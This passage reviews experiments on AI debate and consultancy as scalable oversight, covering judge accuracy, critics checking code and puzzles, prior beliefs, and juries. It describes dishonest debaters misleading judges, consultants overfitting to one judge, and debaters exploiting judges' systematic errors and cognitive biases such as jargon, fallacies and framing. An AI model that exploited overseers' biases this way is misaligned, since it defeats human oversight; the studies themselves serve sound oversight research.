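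### 2024: more persuasive models

Khan and colleagues found a large advantage for debate with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which could not see the story, chose the most persuasive one. Each debate had three rounds, and each argument could have at most 150 words. The judges were another copy of GPT-4-Turbo and 21 people.

| What the judge saw | Model judge | Human judges |
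|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths to test whether persuasive debaters help or mislead a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because their skill at defending correct answers improved faster than their skill at defending wrong ones. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

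Michael pointed out a problem with the consultancy result in the 2024 talk. The model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so consultancy could hardly have scored much above 50%. This resembles the image experiment, where consultancy did badly with a judge that had not learned how the agent chose its cells. The objection applies less to the results with human judges, who scored 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues had found the same difference with human debaters.

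In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried to make their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, less gullible. Before any training, it agreed with their consultants 72% of the time. They fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from the two earlier studies, which made its confidence match its accuracy more closely.

They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to debate against itself. At each turn the model wrote two versions of a speech, the debate continued from both, and they trained it to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's answer. They trained a separate consultant in a similar way but with no opponent. Debates had two turns, and the test used 433 questions.

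Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 points. Training the consultants had no clear effect, so the decline that Khan and colleagues saw did not recur with this judge, although the consultants were also weaker models. The trained debaters used 96% more quoted words than before training, while the consultants used fewer and mostly repeated them. The debaters' improvements also carried over better to GPT-4o, which they had not trained against and which had no training as a judge. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the original judge was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

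Arnesen and colleagues also added two stronger versions of consultancy, which help to explain where debate's advantage comes from.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
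| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Debate scored 9 points higher than single consultancy, but 7 of those points came from the judge reading a case for each answer. The debaters' replies to each other added at most 2 points, and even these may reflect differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. The judge was just as accurate with one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to be the main reason debate would work. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that it helped here, either because the models refuted each other badly or because the judge didn't use the refutations.

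### Why the first two results were null

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their result differs from those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates could last as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not see the story. Later results weaken the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, and their model judges did best after one or two rounds. But the debaters were models, so longer exchanges might still help when the debaters are as good at replying as students on a debate team.

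Hiding the story probably mattered more. Judges who had skimmed the story and read extracts from both sides were already right more than 70% of the time, and time spent on the arguments left them less time for the story. Michael and colleagues' judges could only guess when they had nothing but the question.

The comparison had also changed. In both of Parrish and colleagues' experiments, judges in the main comparison group saw extracts chosen by both sides, so the experiments tested whether arguments add anything to those extracts. In consultancy, the judge sees only the quotations one side has chosen. When debate beats consultancy, the difference therefore reflects the combined value of a second set of quotations and a second set of arguments.

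Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the story hidden from the judge. They let model debaters quote without arguing, argue without quoting, or do both. The model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments made it easier to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept arguments in the main experiment because combining them with quotations is closer to how people use these models. Their result agrees with the null results of 2022. Judges benefit from extracts chosen by two opposing sides, but adding arguments does not make them more accurate.

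### Is this only retrieval?

This suggests an objection to the whole series, that the debaters may be helping the judge only by finding the right passage, as a search engine would. The dataset makes this plausible. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that read long texts, includes 202 questions from QuALITY and reports that extracting paragraphs from the text is enough to solve most of the dataset's questions.

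Khan and colleagues' findings fit the objection. In a survey of 16 of their judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The most common cause of wrong judgments was that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of the debates judged incorrectly. To avoid questions that a single quotation could settle, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context. That makes simple lookup less likely in their experiment, but the debaters could still quote several passages.

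Consultants can find passages too, though, and those in Michael and colleagues' study revealed more of the story than the debaters did. Judges were still less accurate with consultants, because a dishonest consultant quotes only what supports the wrong answer. A second debater has a reason to quote what the first left out. An ordinary search engine has no stake in the answer, but a supervisor who searches with an AI system has to worry about what it omits. The QuALITY experiments therefore show that debate can get relevant evidence out of experts who may be dishonest, but they provide much less evidence that it helps a judge follow difficult reasoning.

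Getting the evidence out is useful in itself, because some real oversight involves more material than a judge can examine. In 2018, Irving and colleagues gave the examples of a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky and the whole internet. If one debater cited a paper as if it applied everywhere, the other would help someone checking the report on quantitative easing by quoting the sentence that limits the paper's conclusion to a single country. Michael and colleagues' debaters settled most questions while revealing less than a twenty-fifth of the story, which is encouraging for much larger collections of text.

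The method would be harder to apply to research papers. A quotation from a story settles what happens in the story, but a quotation from an economics paper shows only what its authors concluded, which may be wrong. The stories Khan and colleagues used were also only about 8,000 tokens long, so their results don't show whether debate would work with a whole scientific literature.

Some points are also hard to prove with a quotation. A debater who says a story never mentions bounty hunters can't quote a passage to show it, so a judge who can't see the story has to rely on the opponent's failure to quote a passage that does. Khan and colleagues considered the correct answer hard to show with quotations in 26% of the debates their human judges got wrong. Michael and colleagues expect a similar problem with knowledge an expert has built up from many examples, such as a doctor's sense that something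 is wrong with a patient.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information from judges leaves their ability to reason intact. Most of the judges in these experiments could have answered the question themselves if given the story and enough time, an advantage that a supervisor might lack.

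## Does debate help a judge who sees the same material as the debaters?

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, quoting a passage adds nothing, so debate has to help in another way, such as by pointing out a mistake the judge would have missed. In experiments from 2024, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone. In 2026, debates between newer models clearly helped judges on some programming problems and logic puzzles, but only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

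### The picture in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. They reduced every question to two answers, one correct and one wrong. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

| Group | What the judge can see | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The question and answers, but not the source text | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation that only the debaters see |
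| Closed | Everything the debaters see | MMLU; TruthfulQA; GPQA (very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry); GSM8KQA (school mathematics); PrOntoQA (logical deduction) |
| Multimodal | Everything the debaters see, including an image | MMMU (college-level questions with images) |

In the extractive tasks, the debaters see material that the judge doesn't, and the results resembled the earlier ones from QuALITY. The other two groups of tasks test whether debate can make up for a difference in ability between the judge and the debaters. For GSM8KQA, the researchers had a model write 32 short programs for each problem, then picked one that gave the correct result and one that didn't. In PrOntoQA, the wrong answer is a copy of the correct chain of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped. A judge that is good enough at arithmetic or logic can check these programs and chains of reasoning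 line by line.

Debate beat consultancy in all three groups but did less well against the judge's own unaided answers:

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

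Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images, and the difference there was not significant (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are therefore the most informative judges.

The researchers read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the PrOntoQA debates, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often found the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge didn't use it. The TruthfulQA debates were more varied, but half involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit the wrong answer.

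Changing the set-up made little difference. Judges did no better after three rounds than after one, and they did no better when debaters chose the most persuasive of four draft arguments. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering sometimes made it less accurate. More persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy on the extractive tasks, but had less effect on the closed ones. Kenton and colleagues thought training might be part of the problem, because developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge debates.

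### Proposer and critic

Kenton and colleagues suggested trying a version of debate in which both debaters choose their positions and may agree. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested such a version, in which a critic either endorses or disputes a proposer's solution over two rounds of argument. The main baseline was open consultancy, which used the same solution but had no critic.

They used 976 contest programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

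The table shows results for five pairings of stronger debaters with a weaker judge. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Judge accuracy, debate | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 80.5% | 87.9% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 80.8% | 91.7% | +14.0 |
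| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 69.7% | 80.7% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 81.9% | 83.1% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 76.4% | 77.6% | −0.2 |

The first three improvements in macro-F1 are statistically significant, and the last two changes are not. The first improvement shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they treat this as the better estimate. The three significant gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points. Accuracy also rose by 7 to 11 points on the same three pairings, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

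Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 60% of the wrong programs after consultancy and about a third after debate. It rejected correct programs about equally often after both protocols. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged solutions without seeing any arguments, it rejected about a third of the correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement almost eliminated those errors.

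One contest problem shows how a critic can help. The task is to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A point's subtree size counts the point itself and everything below it. For n points, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points are directly below the top point. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n, so for some inputs it tried to build a tree that can't exist.

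When Qwen3.5-35B judged this program without a critic, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then tried a three-point example that neither debater had worked through. It found that the sizes added up to 5, more than the input specified, and rejected the program.

### When does a critic help?

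The debaters in this experiment solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. Recursive reward modelling relies on this kind of gap between solving and judging. The gap was present in all five pairings, but debate helped in only three, so it can't explain why the results differed.

Elasky and colleagues found a better explanation in the difference between how well the critic classified solutions and how well the judge did when it saw only the problem and the solution. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.66, and the critic's, calculated from the published error rates, was about 0.86. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.79 alone and the critic about 0.73, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. With the smaller Qwen models, the two scores differed by less than 0.01.

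A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, also evaluated the transcripts from the larger Qwen debaters, which were the same model as this judge. The table shows each judge's macro-F1 with the original and the simpler instructions.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
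| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate scores hardly change, while the consultancy scores rise with a stronger judge or simpler instructions. Much of the original 14-point gain therefore reflects how badly the smaller judge did without a critic. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and look for an input that would make the program fail, and the smaller judge sometimes invented a fault. In one debate, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for overwriting the last item of a list, which the preceding line of code prevented. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, however, simpler instructions lowered the scores in every format.

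Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. They had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything independently. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges had done so in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached after a debate. For gpt-oss-20B, that share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%.

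For example, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table that wrongly said the program handled 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for this second condition is weaker than for the first. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that doesn't check would still benefit from a good critic. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was worse than the judge, so following it more closely would probably have made the judge less accurate. The reviews also came from a single AI model, and no human checked them.

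It is also unclear how much the successful judges contributed. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, as one would expect if they had simply adopted its verdicts. The reviews suggest that they usually did some checking, and the judge in the tree example clearly did. But this critic could take whichever side it thought right, and Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. A judge that does well by following such a critic might do badly with one that tried to mislead it.

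### Rebuttals and second opinions

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's first statement accounted for all of the improvement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For the Gemini models, this reduced the cost per puzzle from $0.49 to $0.13, not counting the proposer's solution. Arnesen and colleagues also found that replies added little when the judge couldn't see the story.

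Some transcripts suggest why. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the correct rule and predicted the same row of the grid as the proposer, but then misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7 and called the answer wrong. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its mistake. In a programming debate, a critic left out a step while tracing a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the missing step. A second round helps only if a debater finds something new to say or admits an error. Models trained to debate might do this more often, but the experiment did not include training.

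Adding a second consultant did not help the judges as much as adding a critic. When two consultants each wrote and defended their own program without seeing the other's, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one got worse. A second consultant helped much more in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, where it supplied quotations from a story the judge couldn't see. In the programming experiment, the judge already had the whole problem and needed someone to test the solution.

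These findings come from only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. The experiment could not reliably detect gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points, so debate may also have helped a little in the other two pairings. In every pairing, the judge and debaters came from the same developer, so the judge may miss the same errors as the debaters.

An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both participants were wrong, and that debate made this worse. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the increase to unclear problem statements and faulty tests, which had marked some reasonable programs as wrong.

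### Letting the models change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with a joint search for the answer. Two models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the specific claim or step behind the disagreement), and then keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer. In the debates used for comparison, both models must keep defending their original answers.

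The researchers used multiple-choice questions from three very hard datasets: GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (designed to test the limits of AI systems). They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept only questions on which the two models in a pair disagreed and one of them was right, 620 in all. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the share of correct answers.

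| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| More accurate of the two models, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset, judge and model pair. But the debate scores were very low. On Humanity's Last Exam, debate judges scored only 33–44%, while choosing between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, because one of the models was always right.

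Jiang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Leaving out some small error terms, it says:

judge accuracy ≈ P(both models end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

Here q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. In debate, neither model can concede, so the first term is zero and accuracy is q. For a judge that can't follow the arguments, q is about one half. If the models can change their answers, they may agree on the right one before the judge has to choose.

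The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% figure therefore mainly measures how often two strong models agree on the right answer, and the weak judge contributes very little. In this respect, the method is closer to multi-agent debate than to supervision. Always trusting the more accurate model would have worked slightly better on average, although a real supervisor might not know which model that was.

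The method also depends on honest models. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and argue that debate would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But in a debate, the opponent still has a reason to attack a wrong answer. In their method, if one model persuades the other to accept a wrong answer, nobody is left to object, and the judges in their study almost never rejected an answer the models agreed on. Debate has this advantage only if the two debaters really do argue against each other, which Engels and colleagues state as an assumption of their own debate game.

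Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage over debate when the judges were better. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge on each dataset, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger judges.

### Why the results differ

This is partly because debate seems to need a judge of middling ability. Gemma 7B in 2024 and the small judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment apparently couldn't tell which side was right even after reading both arguments. Among stronger judges, Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged copies of itself than when it answered alone, and Qwen3.5-122B needed little help to judge programs written by another copy of itself. The clear gains came with judges between these extremes, which could follow criticisms they would not have generated themselves.

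How good the judge has to be probably depends on the task. Gemini 3 Flash judged solutions to the ARC puzzles well after a debate, though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, which is no better than the small judges did on the science questions. If a critic says that a proposed rule fails on the third example, the judge can check that example. A judge who doesn't know the chemistry behind a GPQA question can't check a claim about a reaction this way. The experiments also used different models and rules, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the task.

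The rules matter because an opponent who must always disagree will attack correct answers too. In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, this led judges to reject more of the stronger model's correct answers. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic could endorse a correct solution, and Gemini 3 Flash rejected no correct solutions after a full debate. However, this rule makes the judge depend more on the critic's honesty.

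The experiments also compared debate with baselines that differed in how hard they were to beat. Kenton and colleagues' judges chose between two answers, so answering alone was almost the same task as judging a debate, which made it a demanding baseline. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' baselines tended to accept wrong solutions, which left more room for a critic to help.

Someone checking the report on quantitative easing would meet both kinds of criticism. If a critic said that a table left out two years of data, the reader could check the table. If the critic said that the statistical model was unsuitable and the proposer disagreed, a reader who didn't know the statistics would be in much the same position as the small judges facing graduate-level science.

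## Does debate correct people who start with a mistaken belief?

A judge who knows nothing about a two-answer question will be right about half the time, but one with a mistaken belief will do worse and may also find arguments for the wrong answer more convincing. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgement and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

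A prior belief matters even if the judge weighs every argument fairly. By Bayes' rule, the judge's odds after a debate equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the evidence favours the truth by two to one. A judge who gave the true answer a 50% chance beforehand will give it 67% and choose it, but one who started at 20% will reach only 33% and still choose the wrong answer.

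The QuALITY experiments avoided the problem of mistaken prior beliefs, because people don't have firm opinions about the details of a story they haven't read. But someone who already thinks that quantitative easing failed will not read a report on it as neutrally.

### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges according to their beliefs about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

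Judges first marked a claim as true or false and gave their confidence. They then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o, before giving a second verdict. The models had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask the models questions. Each format had 448 sessions. The table shows judge accuracy before and after the three rounds.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
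|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a statistically significant difference. The difference was also significant among mainstream judges (15 points), but not among sceptics (5 points, p = 0.2). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, so the difference was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

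The sceptics were initially almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so judges' general views did not reliably predict who would misjudge a particular claim. Someone who trusts masks, for instance, might wrongly reject the claim about cloth ones. Comparing the two groups therefore reveals little about people who start with a mistaken belief. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

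### Unfamiliar science

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed questions so that a mistaken general belief would lead to specific errors. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably reject this, since there would have been nothing to ban.

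Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words. In the experiments, 507 people each made one judgment. The table groups these judges by their general belief about the topic and shows their accuracy on the specific statements before and after the debate.

| Protocol | Correct general belief | Mistaken general belief | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
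| Debate (92 people) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question (89 people) | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 50.6% → 58.4% |

Debate produced a significant overall improvement (p = 0.028), while consultancy produced no improvement. People with a mistaken general belief gained the most from debate, but there were only 45 of them and their gain was not significant by itself. After debate, they were still wrong more often than right.

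The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final 9-point lead could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. No outside expert checked the statements either.

The last row of the table reports a test of whether debate changes the general belief or only the answer to one question. After a debate about the American ban, for example, the judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related questions was almost the same as on the debated ones, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. However, accuracy on the related questions was not significantly better than guessing, so the benefit may not carry over at all.

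### Correcting errors and keeping right answers

A protocol can correct judges who were wrong and mislead judges who were right, and average accuracy combines the two effects. The two teams published figures detailed enough to separate them.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and colleagues** | | |
| Wrong at first, right afterwards | 45% | 46% |
| Right at first, wrong afterwards | 15% | 31% |
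| **Carro and colleagues** | | |
| Wrong at first, right afterwards | 35% | 41% |
| Right at first, wrong afterwards | 11% | 44% |

In both studies, debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Debate did better overall because it misled far fewer of the judges who started with the right answer.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the wrong answer changed sides 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the truth, but only 45% of the time in debate, probably because they also heard a case for what they already believed. However, judges who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when a consultant argued for a falsehood. A second debater makes people less likely to change their minds, whether they start out right or wrong, which is useful when nobody knows whether the adviser is honest.

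Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, while their accuracy fell slightly.

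People may also start out believing that the AI system itself is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people checked GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After researching online, they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Giving them a list of questions to research, written by the same model, made no overall difference.

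Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model, and their answers were wrong more often after longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That would raise the score without any real checking of the model's answers, and it would stop working as oversight once the model knew more than the person about everything.

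### Errors that a debater can exploit

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the most common answer will remove most random mistakes, but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Carro and colleagues cite an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), that these systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why even rare errors could matter. Suppose people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter. Debaters choose which questions reach the judge, and training rewards them for winning, so they might learn to steer arguments towards that 1% until most of the questions the judge sees are ones people get wrong.

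The post proposes a rule to guard against this. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob may overrule the judge's answers to a small, fixed share of questions, equal to the share that people are thought to get wrong. Alice can then win only if her argument survives the judge being wrong about any set of questions that small. Someone has to estimate how often people are wrong, and decide whether to measure this on everyday questions or on those that arise in debates. One commenter asked how anyone could estimate the error rate for questions that have no trusted answers.

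There is some evidence that debaters can exploit human biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or a strong early framing, without changing the story's facts. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right (p = 0.002). The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

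Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. They also used only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six model judges. The effect might therefore be smaller in a debate where the opponent can respond, but debaters trained against human judges might find stronger techniques.

### Would a jury help?

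Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. The case for juries rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, and with seven judges this rises to 87%. Voting lowers accuracy if most judges are mistaken. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of seven 29%.

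AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists three open questions: pooling judgments, weighting them by confidence and letting judges confer. Carro and colleagues tested all three. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after (p = 0.028). Individual judges in the same experiments averaged about 59% after the debate, so voting added perhaps 6 points.

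After the debate, the groups' weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had the correct general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had a mistaken one. Discussing the question in a chat room made people more confident but no more accurate.

Juries of AI models helped less. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, telling some copies to hold the correct general belief and others the mistaken one. Neither voting nor increasing the panel from three judges to seven made a significant difference. During discussion, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

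With seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). This supports the case for diversity, although the judges also had different demographic personas, which may have contributed to the gain. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so the simplest kind of diverse jury remains untested with AI judges.

Other work on model juries, without debaters, suggests that jurors' errors are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors running the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, seven jurors provide about as much information as one. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage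 points.

### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments use claims with a known answer, but many strongly held beliefs concern questions that have none. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics for this reason. A debate on such a topic might change people's minds, but researchers could not tell whether the change was an improvement.

The nearest test is in an earlier paper by Carro and colleagues, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). It used subjective questions and measured how persuasive the debaters were, not whether the judge was right. Models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. When the debaters took turns, judges tended to side with whoever spoke second.

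This is encouraging if the model's view is correct, because the model will argue best for what it believes. But debates could tend to favour the model's opinion on questions such as whether quantitative easing was fair to savers. Two copies of the same model would share that opinion, so the copy arguing against it would be the weaker advocate.

### Using models in place of people

Most debate experiments use model judges because they are cheaper and faster than people, but the results on prior beliefs suggest that models are poor substitutes. When Carro and colleagues did not assign model judges a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). The larger models probably knew many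 of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debate than people did.

The researchers created mistaken judges by telling models which general belief to hold. The table compares the accuracy of four of these models with that of people who really held the mistaken belief.

| Judge with a mistaken general belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
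| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

An experiment that used only Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2 would have suggested that debate strengthens mistaken beliefs. However, the models were following a prompt, which may be quite different from believing something. The prompt told them to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, and a model could reasonably prioritize either instruction.

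In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate looked better when GPT-4o replaced the human judges, using personas that matched their backgrounds and beliefs. The simulated judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. The simulated judges agreed with their human counterparts in 66% of debates. Two judges with those accuracy rates would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, so the personas captured little of how each person judged.

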